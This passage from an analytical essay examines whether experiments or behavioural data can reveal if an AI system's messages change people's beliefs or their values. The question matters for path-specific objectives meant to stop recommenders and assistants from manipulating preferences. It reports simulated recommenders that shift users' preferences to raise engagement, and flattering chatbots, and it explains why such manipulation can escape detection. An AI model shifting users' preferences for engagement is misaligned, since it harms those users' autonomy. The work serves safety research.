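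The last two rows of the table show which experiments would distinguish the three models. If an experimenter could set a person's belief, V would change in the chain but not in the other two models. Setting V would then distinguish the fork from the reverse chain.

Eberhardt and Scheines distinguish hard interventions from soft ones. A hard intervention takes control of a variable and disconnects it from its usual causes, as when a coin toss decides who gets a drug. A soft intervention adds an influence and leaves the usual causes in place, as when a researcher gives everyone in a group an extra $10,000 a year, whatever they already earn. Eberhardt and Scheines cite an argument by the philosopher John Campbell that hard interventions on mental states are impossible. An experimenter can get someone to believe something, but the belief will still depend on that person's earlier beliefs and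 experiences. If it didn't, one could doubt whether they were still the same person.

Using soft interventions need not be a serious obstacle by itself. If an experimenter adds a random nudge N to B, V rises by N in the chain and does not change in the fork. Eberhardt and Scheines show that soft interventions on each of two variables can reveal an arrow between them and its direction, even if the two share a hidden cause. This requires each nudge to be random and to act directly only on its own target.

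With three variables, soft interventions can fail to identify the causal graph. Eberhardt and Scheines describe two graphs in which one variable affects a second, which affects a third. Only one graph also has a direct arrow from the first variable to the third. If every pair of variables has a hidden common cause, no test of independence can tell the graphs apart, even with soft interventions on all three variables. So an experimenter could establish that beliefs transmit some of the effect of a chatbot's message and still not know whether the message also affects preferences directly.

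Measuring the strength of each effect helps if the effects are linear. Suppose the message raises belief by 2 points, and a nudge that raises belief by 1 point raises the preference by 0.5 points. The message should then raise the preference by 1 point through belief. If the preference rises by 1.6 points, the other 0.6 must come through another route. Eberhardt reports a proof that, in linear models, experiments on one variable at a time can recover the whole graph, even with hidden common causes and without assuming faithfulness.

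But this arithmetic also assumes that everyone responds alike. Imai and colleagues warn that multiplying average effects can give an answer with the wrong sign. For example, the message might raise belief by 3 points in half the population, where each point of belief lowers the preference by 1. In the other half, it might lower belief by 1 point, where each point of belief raises the preference by 3. Both average effects are then +1, so multiplying them suggests that the message raises the preference by 1 through belief, when it actually lowers everyone's preference by 3. This matters for a chatbot that adapts to each user, because the average effect may not describe any of its users.

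### Effects that experiments cannot see

If the effects are not linear, experiments that set one variable at a time may not be enough to find the arrows, however large the experiments are. Eberhardt constructs two models of x, y and z with hidden common causes. In both models, x affects y and y affects z, but x also affects z directly in only one of them. The models give identical results under observation and under every experiment that sets a single variable. An experimenter has to set x and y together to tell them apart. In the worst case, a researcher who assumes only the Markov condition, faithfulness and the absence of loops needs experiments that set all but one of the measured variables at once.

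Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* goes further, describing two models that no combination of hard interventions on the measured variables can tell apart. Translated into messages and beliefs, the first model has the message affecting a preference only through a belief. In the second, the message also has a direct effect on some of the people who hold the belief. For 40% of these people, the direct effect lowers the probability of having the preference from 0.8 to 0.65. For the other 60%, the direct effect raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9. The average change is 0.4 × (−0.15) + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0. An unmeasured trait separates the two groups, so the experimenter sees only the average.

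A designer worried about manipulation would want to know about such a message, because it pushes people in opposite directions while bypassing their beliefs. The example may seem contrived because it requires the effects to balance exactly, and a stronger version of faithfulness would exclude it. Eberhardt accepts that exact balance has probability zero in the mathematical sense, but notes that approximate balance is enough to make a test on a finite sample fail.

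A soft intervention can succeed here although every hard one fails, because a hard intervention on belief removes the hidden trait's influence on who acquires the belief, while a soft one can preserve it. Suppose the experimenter raises the probability of acquiring the belief from 0.80 to 0.85, but only for people in the 40% who saw the message. These people make up a slightly larger share of believers, and the direct effects no longer balance. With Eberhardt's numbers, the preference becomes about 0.2 percentage points less common among believers who saw the message, so an experiment would need hundreds of thousands of participants to detect the change. The experimenter would also have to target people with a trait nobody has measured. A similar nudge to people in the 40% who have not seen the message would reveal nothing.

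### Fat-handed interventions

All these results assume that the experimenter's nudge acts directly on its target and on nothing else. Eronen (2018) argues in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* that this is unlikely in psychology, because interventions on people's minds tend to be soft and "fat-handed", meaning they change several variables at once. In *Causal inference on human behaviour*, a review that Eronen co-wrote, Bailey, Jung and colleagues (2024) ask how anyone could make a person happier without also changing their mood. If the person's health then improves, happiness may not be the cause.

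Beliefs are also hard to change in isolation. Footage from a farm can convince people that animals suffer, but it may also upset them. A table of statistics is less upsetting, but it may suggest that the experimenter disapproves of eating meat. In the fork, belief (B) has no effect on preference (V). But if a nudge meant for B also raises V by the same amount, the experimenter will see the two rise together and wrongly conclude that belief drives preference.

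Checking for side effects is difficult too, because the experimenter would have to know what else the nudge might have changed and measure each of those things reliably. Even a perfect survey of B and V would show only that both had changed, which is what the experimenter was trying to explain.

Eronen concludes that researchers have no conceptual tools for causal inference from interventions that are both soft and fat-handed. Formal work has since weakened this claim. *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions* develops a method for systems with hidden common causes in which the researcher does not know which variables an intervention directly affected. The method combines observational and experimental data and looks for relationships that stay the same across them. But such methods recover a class of graphs that fit the data, and this class can still contain the graphs a designer needs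 to tell apart. If a message about farming might have directly affected B, V or both, the chain and the fork both remain possible.

Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, raises a more lasting objection. Discovery algorithms give informative results only if the researcher already knows a good deal about the causal structure or makes strong assumptions, such as that there are no hidden common causes. Eronen argues that psychology has neither the necessary knowledge nor good grounds for such assumptions. Friend (2024) defends a theory of causation that permits "soft control", in which an intervention may also affect variables off the path under study. This theory may make it possible to defend the idea that beliefs cause preferences, but an experimenter can't use it to work out how much of a particular change came through belief.

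Fat-handed interventions can still provide evidence against a graph. If a factsheet makes people much more convinced that animals suffer but V does not change, the chain can be correct only if some side effect of the factsheet cancelled the influence of belief. If V does change, any side effect that pushes V in the same direction could also explain the change. Such experiments are therefore better at showing that a belief does not drive a preference than at showing that it does.

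### Designs that manipulate the belief

Imai and colleagues propose several designs for studying an intermediate variable. One of their examples is a 2008 experiment by Brader and others on how news coverage affects views on immigration. Participants read a story with a positive or negative tone and a picture of either a Latino or a white immigrant. Those who got the negative story with the Latino immigrant were the most anxious and the most opposed to immigration. Brader and others estimated how much of the effect came through anxiety, but they had randomised only the story, so their estimate is valid only if nothing unmeasured influenced both anxiety and opposition.

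In a parallel design, researchers randomly split the participants into two halves, varying only the message in one and both the message and the intermediate variable in the other. This yields the indirect effect under two further assumptions. Being given a value of the intermediate variable must have the same effect as arriving at that value naturally, and for each person, the variable's influence on the outcome must not depend on which message they got. An experiment can test the second assumption only on average, and Imai and colleagues describe a population that passes this test although the assumption is false for everyone in it. For that population, the design gives an indirect effect of 0 when the true value is 1. Without the second assumption, the design gives only a range for the indirect effect, but sometimes the whole range lies on one side of zero, which cannot happen when only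 the message is randomised.

Neuroscience is a rare case where researchers can manipulate the intermediate variable fairly directly. In one experiment that Imai and colleagues discuss, people received fair or unfair offers of money while magnetic pulses changed activity in part of the prefrontal cortex. All participants wore the same apparatus and could not tell whether the pulses were real, which makes it more plausible that the procedure affected their answers only by changing that activity. But the pulses had a smaller effect on responses to fair offers than to unfair ones, so the assumption that the offer and the brain activity do not interact appears to be false.

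A crossover design comes closest to creating the nested counterfactual. The experimenter shows a person the message, records the resulting belief, then removes the message while holding the belief at that level. The difference between the person's preferences in the two conditions is the direct effect of the message. But as with the job-search workshops, lasting effects of the first condition would bias the comparison, and removing a persuasive message does not make a person forget it.

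Imai and colleagues also suggest encouragement designs, in which experimenters nudge the intermediate variable instead of setting it. For the farming message, they could assign people at random to see it or not, and independently offer some of them a factsheet. This design suits beliefs better than trying to set them directly, and a subtle nudge is less likely to have side effects. But the results apply only to people whose beliefs respond to the factsheet. These may not be the people a designer is most worried about, such as users who trust whatever the chatbot tells them.

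### Repeated measurement, varied messages and invariance

Repeated surveys remove the influence of stable hidden causes such as U. Researchers measure B and V before and after the message, then subtract the first answers from the second. In the example, both belief and preference rise by exactly 1 for everyone who saw the message. This happens in all three models, so removing U does not reveal the route.

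The order of changes may help show which caused which. If beliefs shift at once and preferences only a week later, it seems unlikely that the change in preferences caused the change in beliefs, but the message could also have a slow direct effect on preferences. The interval between surveys matters too. Bailey and colleagues note that a drink may raise someone's self-confidence for an evening, which a survey a week later would miss. Beliefs and preferences could likewise seem to change together only because the survey came too late to show which changed first.

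Another approach is to use many messages that are likely to have different side effects, which Bailey and colleagues call triangulation. Suppose one message raises belief by 1 point and preference by 1 point, while another raises belief by 2 points but preference still by only 1. Belief cannot then be the only route if its effect is linear. To work out how much it contributes, let b be the amount by which a message changes belief, v the amount by which it changes preference, and d its direct effect on preference. Then

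v = βb + d,

where β is the same for every message but d may differ. Ten messages give ten equations with eleven unknowns, and each further message adds one equation and one unknown. Researchers can solve for β only if they assume something about the direct effects, for example that a particular message has none. A dry factsheet may be a better candidate than a photograph of a piglet, but this is a judgement about people that the ten experiments did not test.

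*Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (Waldorp, Kossakowski and van der Maas, 2021) uses a more systematic method, invariant causal prediction. If a researcher has found all the direct causes of a variable, that variable should depend on those causes in the same way in every setting, including settings where someone has intervened on other variables. The algorithm tries every set of possible causes, keeps the sets that pass this test, and reports the variables common to all of them. An intervention can affect more than one variable, so the method tolerates some fat-handedness.

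Waldorp and colleagues applied it to a study of attitudes to meat. Participants rated 11 statements on a seven-point scale, some about facts, such as that meat production harms the environment, and others about morals or feelings, such as guilt over eating meat. Participants then read a scenario aimed at one of the statements and rated all 11 again, and the researchers repeated this for each statement. The algorithm found arrows among seven of the statements. One ran from the belief that eating meat contributes to animal suffering to feelings of guilt. Another ran from moral disapproval of eating meat to support for a meat tax, and a third ran from that support to guilt.

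The evidence for this arrow from a belief to a feeling is weak, although a designer would want results of this kind. Waldorp and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory, did not correct for the number of comparisons, and assumed linear effects. The scenarios were also fat-handed, meaning that they could change several variables at once. One told participants that the meat industry emits a great deal of carbon dioxide, then asked how this influenced their attitude to eating meat. The method can handle a scenario that changes several causes of guilt, but not one that changes guilt directly, and the analysis included all the scenarios, even the one aimed at guilt itself.

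The same weakness appears in the three models. If every message raises belief (B) and preference (V) by equal amounts, V depends on B in the same way in every setting, and the algorithm will report that belief causes preference even when the fork is the true model.

### What experiments with AI have measured

Experiments on AI persuasion usually randomise the AI's behaviour and measure its effects on people, so they can show that the AI changed something, but not through which causal path. Cheng and colleagues tested flattering chatbots and measured a belief (whether the participant had been in the right), an intention (to repair the relationship) and attitudes to the chatbot. They did not directly measure how much participants cared about the other person, which is the value at stake.

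Flattery raised certainty by about twice as much as it lowered willingness to repair the relationship. These averages are consistent with belief explaining the whole effect, if each point of certainty reduces willingness by about half a point. They are also consistent with certainty making no difference and flattery reducing willingness in some other way.

A follow-up could use an encouragement design, in which the experimenters randomly show some participants a verdict on the quarrel from uninvolved readers, alongside the choice of chatbot. If the verdict changed people's certainty but not their willingness to make up, belief would be an unlikely explanation for the effect of flattery. If both changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because being told they were in the wrong may also shame people into apologising.

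Gauthier and colleagues measured the political attitudes and behaviour of X users, and found that switching to the algorithmic feed changed both. This result fits all three patterns. The feed may have changed people's opinions, which made them use the site more. It may have changed opinions and engagement separately. Or it may have kept people on the site for longer, and the extra time may have changed their opinions. A path-specific objective that treats opinions as delicate would withhold credit for the additional engagement only in the first case. Opinions on policy also combine beliefs and values, since people can disagree about a tax because they expect different consequences or because they care about different things. The intervention was also very fat-handed, because seven weeks of posts could affect many beliefs and preferences at once.

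In their laboratory test of manipulation, Williams and colleagues measured behaviour and ratings, but because their users were simulated, an experimenter could rewind a conversation, add to the user's description the belief that smoking is dangerous, and run the same messages again. This is much closer to setting a belief than anything one could do to a person. The edit might still be fat-handed, meaning that it changes more than the intended belief, because a model told that its character fears smoking may also play someone more cautious in general. The experimenter could test for that by running the conversation many times with different wordings, but any arrows found this way would describe how a language model plays a smoker.

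## Can a preference variable be recovered when no one measures it?

Few deployed systems have an accurate survey of their users' beliefs and preferences, so the preference node is usually latent and has to be inferred from behaviour. A designer can infer it by assuming how preferences produce choices, but this assumption already determines much of what the designer wanted to find out. Without it, the designer can't learn which hidden variable the objective should block, however many experiments they run with messages.

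### Inferring preferences from clicks

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wanted to predict, before a new recommender was released, how it would change people's preferences. In their model, each user has a hidden internal state, which includes their preferences and anything else that affects their later behaviour. At each step, the recommender shows a set of items, the user picks one, and the internal state changes in a way that depends on the items shown.

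The researchers do not assume that they know how the state changes. They do assume a choice model, which is a formula for how likely a person with given preferences is to pick each item:

probability of choosing x ∝ (share of x in the selection) × exp(β × value of x to the user)

The number β expresses how closely choices follow preferences. If β is zero, users pick at random from what they see, and if it is very large, they almost always pick their favourite. The researchers then train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, as follows:

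1. The network reads a user's past selections and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences.
2. The choice model converts that distribution, together with the next selection, into probabilities for the next choice.
3. Training adjusts the network so that the choice the user really made becomes more probable.

The network is never given any preferences. To find out what a new recommender would do, the researchers let it make a selection, then they sample a choice from the network's prediction, add both to the history and repeat.

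Carroll and colleagues simulated users because the results can only be checked if the users' preferences are known. Items and preferences are directions on a circle, and users value an item more the closer its direction is to their own. Users drift towards preferences that they expect the available items to satisfy, an idea adapted from an economic theory. All users' preferences start near 130°. Users whose preferences reach 270° choose much more consistently than those at 80° (β is 4 instead of 1), so a recommender can get more engagement by moving users to 270°. The network trained on 7,500 of the 10,000 simulated histories, each ten steps long.

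On the remaining histories, the network predicted users' next preferences about as well as exact inference using the true rules of preference change. It also predicted how preferences would drift among 1,000 users who received random recommendations. No recommender in the training data had behaved exactly that way, although half of the data came from a similar one.

A path-specific objective requires estimating what a particular user would have come to prefer if a different recommender had served them from the start. This is harder, and the network did somewhat worse at it. It can reconstruct a user's initial preferences from their history, but not the rest of their initial state, which also affects how their preferences would have developed.

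Carroll and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train recommenders with and without a penalty for changing preferences. The unpenalised recommender maximises the value of the chosen items under the user's current preferences. The penalised one gives equal weight to the items' value under the user's current preferences, initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have had with random recommendations. The third value resembles a path-specific score whose default is a random recommender, except that the user still makes choices based on the changed preferences. The table shows average totals per user, calculated from the true preferences except in the last row.

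| | Trained on the simulated users, no penalty | Trained on the simulated users, penalty | Trained on the network's predictions, no penalty | Trained on the network's predictions, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value under current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Value under initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Value under preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 | −1.83 | 4.43 |
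| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 | 3.36 | 15.52 |
| Sum as estimated by the network | 8.91 | 14.87 | 7.17 | 15.15 |

Without the penalty, users ended up with items that they would have disliked at the start. The penalty prevented this with some loss of engagement, and it worked nearly as well when the recommender trained only on the network's predictions. The network also ranked the penalised recommenders above the unpenalised ones. But the network's estimates were worst where a designer would most need them. For the unpenalised recommender that trained on the network's predictions, the network estimated a sum of 7.17, but the true sum was 3.36.

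### What makes the hidden variable a preference

These results depend on the choice model, because nothing else in the method connects the network's output to preferences. Carroll and colleagues call a known choice model "almost a necessity". Standard algorithms can learn a hidden state's dynamics and its connection to behaviour together, but the usual one assumes linear dynamics and a known number of hidden dimensions, and the researchers expect neither assumption to hold for real users. One could also predict behaviour directly, without a choice model, but the prediction would then contain no preference variable.

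Suppose a user chooses between cycling and gardening videos, and u is how much more they value cycling. If the selection contains equal numbers of both, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−βu)) that they choose cycling. After some weeks with a recommender, this probability rises from 73% to 88%, which means that βu has risen from 1 to 2. The user's preference for cycling, u, may have doubled. Or u may be the same while β has doubled, so that their choices follow their taste more closely, perhaps because they have learned to judge a video from its thumbnail. An objective that holds u at its default rewards none of the rise in the first case and all of it in the second. Data on more topics would help only partly, because raising β has the same effect on choices as strengthening every taste in proportion.

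Carroll and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong choice model by giving the network incorrect values of β for different parts of the circle. The network still predicted preferences about as well as exact inference did, though larger errors made the results worse. They also found that less accurate choice models predicted held-out choices less well, so a designer could compare several models and keep the one that predicts best.

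This is a useful check, but the incorrect model still had the right form. It assumed that people choose by comparing items with their preferences, and that past recommendations affect present choices only through those preferences. If real people also clicked out of habit, the method would record the habit as a preference. Comparing predictions would expose the mistake only if another candidate model predicted choices better, and two models with different hidden variables can make identical predictions. The researchers acknowledge that several distributions over preferences can imply the same distribution over choices, which may make the correct one unidentifiable. In their simulation, restricting the network to smooth distributions with a few peaks was enough to find good answers, but such distributions describe the simulated users' preferences well.

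They also acknowledge that real users' preferences probably change through their beliefs about the world, and that modeling them would take a larger and more varied dataset. The simulated users had beliefs only about what the recommender would show next. They describe their preference variable as "a latent for instantaneous behavior", which may not capture what a person wants in the long run.

### Two graphs with the same clicks

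The ambiguity does not come from this particular choice model or from a shortage of data. Consider a person with two hidden variables, node 1 and node 2, who receives messages of varying strength. Each model in the table has the form

next state = F × state + input × message, and clicks = output × state,

where F is a matrix that describes how the nodes affect themselves and each other. All quantities are deviations from the person's usual level, so they can be negative.

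| | Parallel model | Relay model |
|---|---|---|
| F | [[0.9, 0], [0, 0.5]] | [[0.9, 0], [0.4, 0.5]] |
| Input | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Output | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Node 1 at the next step | 0.9 × node 1 + message | 0.9 × node 1 + message |
| Node 2 at the next step | 0.5 × node 2 | 0.4 × node 1 + 0.5 × node 2 + message |
| Clicks | node 1 + node 2 | node 2 |
| Extra clicks after one message of strength 1 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, … | 1, 0.9, 0.81, … |
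| Total extra clicks | 10 | 10 |
| Total if the designer holds node 2 at its default | 10 | 0 |
| Total if the designer holds node 1 at its default | 0 | 2 |

Messages don't affect node 2 in the parallel model, while in the relay model they affect clicks only through it. Yet both models give the same clicks after any sequence of messages, because node 2 of the relay model is the sum of the parallel model's two nodes. If the designer labels node 2 "preferences" and blocks influence through it, the message's score includes all 10 extra clicks in the parallel model and none in the relay model. No experiment that varies messages and counts clicks can show which score is right.

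In the parallel model, node 1 alone accounts for the response to messages, but node 2 is still needed if people start with different values of it or random events disturb it. Clicks then contain another component, which halves at every step, and explaining it takes a second hidden variable. The two models still agree on every observation.

The same construction works for any linear system. *Federated Causal Representation Learning in State-Space Systems for Decentralized Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) states that, for every invertible matrix T, replacing F with TFT⁻¹, the input with T × input and the output with output × T⁻¹ leaves the observations unchanged. In the example, T adds node 1 to node 2. Data on inputs and outputs do determine the transfer function, which describes how the output responds to every possible input. A designer can therefore learn a message's ordinary score from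 experiments, but not how much of that score passes through a particular hidden node.

Researchers often deal with such ambiguity by choosing the model with the fewest arrows. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, explains that this does not solve the problem, because equivalent models fit the data equally well and a preference for few arrows only selects one of them. Here it would select the parallel model, which has no arrow between the hidden nodes, even for a person whom the relay model describes correctly. Assuming that each hidden variable has its own independent shocks rules out some alternatives, but Elvira shows that a continuous family remains.

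Recommenders that use more complicated equations have the same problem. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, consider a system that divides a user's hidden preferences into a stable part and a part that varies with circumstances. They prove that one can mix the two parts, adjust the rule that turns preferences into clicks to compensate, and get exactly the same clicks. Even unlimited data would not reduce this ambiguity, which they call preference entanglement, so the division a system produces comes from its built-in assumptions.

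Wang and colleagues restore a unique division by adding assumptions. The hidden circumstances must follow a known family of distributions that depends on observed facts about the user, their effect on preferences must be a polynomial, and the observed facts must vary enough. The resulting recommender beat thirteen others on all twelve measures of ranking quality, across three datasets. This is good evidence that the assumptions help predict clicks when circumstances change, but much weaker evidence that the recovered parts are the right ones. Wang and colleagues note that the condition for a unique division cannot be checked directly.

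### Fixing the coordinates

Elvira concludes that the arrows of a recovered graph can be interpreted only if the researcher can tie the hidden variables to real quantities, for example by knowing how each variable affects the measurements or that certain arrows are impossible. Cardiologists who record electrical activity in the heart can do this because they know where their electrodes are and that the signal spreads only between neighbouring regions. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a message affects a preference.

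Knowing how the hidden variables affect clicks is not always enough. Suppose the designer learned that clicks are the sum of the two nodes, as in the parallel model. This rules out the relay model, but a model with the relay model's F, an input of (0.5, 0.5) and an output of (1, 1) still produces the same clicks. In this model, holding node 2 at its default leaves a score of 5 instead of 10. With one measurement and two hidden variables, too many models remain possible. To rule them all out, Elvira requires at least as many measurements as hidden variables, with each combination of hidden variables affecting the measurements in a distinct, known way.

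Carroll and colleagues make a stronger assumption. In their model, the current selection affects a choice directly, but earlier selections affect it only through preferences. In the two-node example, this corresponds to an output of (0, 1), as in the relay model. This does determine node 2, which is then simply the person's tendency to click. It also means that any lasting effect of a message on clicks counts as a change of preference. If a recommender taught a beginner to repair bicycles and the beginner later watched more advanced repair videos, a path-specific objective built on this model would give the recommender no credit for the later views. That may be acceptable for the sake of safety, but it follows from the choice model, and no data about the beginner could show whether it is right.

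### Intervening on the hidden variables

Causal representation learning is a field of machine learning that tries to recover hidden variables, and the causal links between them, from measurements that mix them together. For example, it might try to recover the positions of objects from the pixels of an image. The field starts from an impossibility result. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that without further assumptions, the hidden variables cannot be identified even in the easiest case, where none of them affects any other.

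Most positive results guarantee recovery up to relabelling and rescaling. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) defines this to mean that each learned variable corresponds to exactly one true variable, possibly in a different order and on a different scale. Rescaling does not harm a path-specific objective, just as a thermostat can hold a room at its usual temperature in either Celsius or Fahrenheit. Mixing two true variables into one learned variable does harm the objective, as the parallel and relay models show.

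Researchers can intervene on the hidden variables themselves to rule out mixtures. In the two-node example, suppose an experimenter sends one message and then resets node 2 to zero. In the parallel model, node 2 was already at zero, so clicks continue at 1 and then 0.9. In the relay model, clicks fall to 0 and then recover to 0.4. The experiment separates the models only because the reset is a hard intervention. If node 2's new value might still depend on node 1, either model could explain either result.

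Squires and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2023. According to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), if the hidden variables affect one another and the measurements linearly, one hard intervention on each hidden variable is enough to recover the variables and the arrows between them, and in the worst case it is also necessary. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) reports that when the measurements are linear in the hidden variables, hard interventions can succeed even if each one affects several variables and nobody knows which. If the interventions are soft, though, each recovered variable may be mixed with the variables upstream of it.

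This result matters for experiments with people, where interventions tend to be both soft and fat-handed, meaning that they affect several mental states at once. Fat-handedness need not prevent recovery if different interventions affect different combinations of states. Softness is harder to overcome, because it is why a recovered preference may still contain some belief.

Ng and colleagues come closer to realistic conditions. They allow soft interventions that affect several unknown variables, and the hidden variables may affect the measurements in complicated ways. Under their assumptions, researchers can recover every arrow from data gathered in enough environments, meaning conditions that change how the hidden variables behave. By their formulas, even two hidden variables with an arrow between them require at least eight environments.

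Even then, each variable is recovered only up to mixing with some of its causes. A cause can be mixed into a variable if it also directly affects every other hidden variable that the variable affects. Suppose belief B affects value V, and V affects no other hidden variable. B then meets the condition trivially, so the procedure can find the arrow from B to V and still return a mixture such as V + 0.5B in place of V. If a designer with all the right arrows holds this mixture at its default instead of V while a message raises B by 2, the objective scores the message as though V had fallen by 1.

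### Do any data about people qualify?

The closest human data come from electrical stimulation of the brain. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas et al., 2026) proves that hard interventions can recover hidden variables that change over time, even when their dynamics are nonlinear. The variables are recovered up to order, scale and a constant shift. For every pair of hidden variables, the data must include an intervention that affects exactly one of them.

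Tolle and colleagues applied their method to recordings from a macaque and from a person with epilepsy. The human data comprised 423 trials with stimulation at 50 sites, one of which the researchers kept out of the training data. At that site, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71, compared with 0.37 for a linear version of the model. This shows that the method can predict how a human brain responds to interventions, but not that the hidden variables are correct, because nobody knows what the correct ones are. The held-out site was also only 3.5 millimetres from a training site, there was only one patient, and the researchers warn that real stimulation may not be a perfectly hard intervention. The hidden variables describe electrical activity, so someone looking for preferences among them would still have to work out how that activity relates to what the patient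 wants.

Their simulations also suggest that reproducing behaviour well is weak evidence that a preference model is right. In a simulated system with two stable states, recovery of the hidden variables improved from near chance without interventions to nearly perfect with about 600. Reconstruction of the observations was close to its maximum throughout, even when the models had the hidden variables wrong. How well a model predicted a whole sequence from its starting point was a much better guide to whether it had recovered them. But that test would not distinguish the parallel and relay models, because their predictions are identical for every sequence of messages.

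Methods with proofs behind them can also fail on systems much simpler than people. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) built a light tunnel with five controls: the brightness of red, green and blue lamps and the angles of two polarising filters. They photographed the resulting light with a camera. An ordinary network trained on photographs labelled with the true settings recovered those settings reliably, so the images contained the necessary information. None of the three representative methods the researchers tested without labels recovered the controls consistently.

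One of these methods received 60,000 images, including a set for interventions on each control. On a scale where 1 is perfect recovery, it scored 0.285, and its graphs varied widely between runs. It scored 0.891 on images from a noiseless simulation of the same tunnel. Gamella and colleagues suspect that ordinary measurement noise caused the difference. Clicks are a much noisier record of a person's preferences than these images are of the tunnel's three lamps and two filters.

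Platforms do have many environments, because they constantly run A/B tests, which show different versions of a service to randomly chosen users. But these tests may not meet the conditions of Ng and colleagues' theorem. The theorem requires the measurements to determine the hidden variables exactly, which a handful of yes-or-no clicks cannot do. It also requires the relationship between hidden variables and measurements to be the same in every environment, and an A/B test can change that relationship. For example, a larger button can attract more clicks without changing users' preferences.

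The records can also be misleading. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, describe an A/B test between two recommenders, only one of which uses a certain fact about each user, such as age. If both train on the combined records, the one that doesn't use age misestimates the effect of its own recommendations, because age affected both what many users saw and what they clicked. Training each recommender only on its own records solves this problem but leaves each with less data.

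Some results do not require interventions. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes one that requires each hidden variable to have at least two "pure children", which are variables that depend on it and on no other hidden variable. A platform would need, for example, two signals that reflect what users want but are unaffected by what they believe or how they feel. Another result uses natural variation between contexts, but it requires a reference context in which the hidden variables do not influence one another. For people, this would be a situation in which beliefs do not affect preferences, and it is hard to see how anyone could find or recognise one.

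Engineers at Spotify decided against full recovery. In *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) write that the necessary assumptions can be difficult to justify for recorded recommendation data. They trained a recommender to discard song information that only reflects which users the old system had shown each song to. This substantially increased engagement in an A/B test with millions of users. But they state that their method "does not recover latent factors or enable counterfactual queries", and a path-specific objective needs both.

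Even if an algorithm overcame all these obstacles and recovered a person's hidden variables, unmixed and with the right arrows between them, the variables would be unnamed and in arbitrary order. The designer would still have to decide which of them to treat as delicate. Looking at how each variable affects the person's choices may not distinguish preferences from beliefs, because wanting an outcome more can affect a choice in the same way as thinking it more likely.

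## Can choices show whether a value or a belief has changed?

Under the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, a designer cannot tell from a person's choices whether a message changed the person's beliefs or their values, because the theory's formula multiplies the two together. This is true even if the designer can observe any number of choices without noise, and knows that the message can affect both beliefs and values, that both affect what the person chooses, and which formula combines them.

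### Probability times utility

The theory is subjective expected utility, for which the statistician Leonard Savage supplied a set of axioms in 1954. It describes the world as a set of possible states, such as "flood" and "no flood". An option is anything that gives the person an outcome in each state, such as an insurance policy or a bet. The person attaches a probability p(s) to each state s, which is their belief, and a utility u(s, x) to receiving outcome x in that state, which is how much they want it there. They choose the option with the highest expected utility:

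p(1) × u(1, x₁) + p(2) × u(2, x₂) + …

Here x₁ is the outcome the option gives in state 1, and so on. Utility is state-dependent if the same payoff can be worth more in one state than in another. For example, money may be worth more to someone if their kitchen has flooded than if it hasn't.

The belief appears in this sum only as a multiplier of utility, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. Take any other belief q that, like p, gives every state a probability above zero, and define new utilities by

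u′(s, x) = u(s, x) × p(s) / q(s).

In every state, q(s) × u′(s, x) then equals p(s) × u(s, x), because q(s) cancels. Each term of the sum stays the same, so every option keeps its value. A person with belief q and utilities u′ therefore makes the same choices as a person with belief p and utilities u. Economists call this the identification problem of subjective expected utility. Tsakas (2025) proves the result for any finite number of states in *Belief identification by proxy* and concludes that even a complete record of someone's choices between such options would not reveal their belief.

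In a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, which Tsakas quotes, Savage called the problem serious but said he was "willing to live with it" until something better turned up.

### An assistant sells a flood policy

An insurance policy leaves its owner 5 units of money better off if there is a flood and 1 unit worse off if there is not. Suppose someone puts the probability of a flood at 0.1 and values a unit of money equally whether or not there is a flood. They value the policy at 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4, so they decline it. Then an AI assistant sends them a message about floods, and they buy the policy. Their other bets also change, and all of them are now consistent with valuing the policy at 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = +0.2.

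Perhaps the message told them how often the river has burst its banks, and their belief rose to 0.2. Or perhaps it described a family who could not afford repairs. In that case, their belief may have stayed at 0.1 while a unit of money came to be worth 2 in a flood and 8/9 otherwise. The policy's value is then 0.1 × 2 × 5 − 0.9 × 8/9 × 1, which is also +0.2. The two explanations agree about every other bet too. If a bet pays x in a flood and y otherwise, its value is

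0.2x + 0.8y = (0.1 × 2)x + (0.9 × 8/9)y.

Offering the person a larger policy, a bet against the flood or a thousand different bets would therefore not show whether the message changed a value or a belief. The wording of the message is only a weak clue, since a vivid story about a family can also make a flood seem more likely.

Suppose the assistant earns a reward of 1 for each sale, and the designer treats only values as delicate. The path-specific objective then gives the reward only if the person would still buy with money at its old worth to them and their belief free to respond to the message. The table adds two more explanations that fit the same choices.

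| What the message did | Belief in a flood | Worth of a unit in a flood | Worth of a unit otherwise | Value of the policy | Value with the old worths restored | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the belief | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 1 |
| Changed the values | 0.1 | 2 | 8/9 | +0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Raised the belief and changed the values | 0.15 | 4/3 | 16/17 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Lowered the belief and changed the values | 0.05 | 4 | 16/19 | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |

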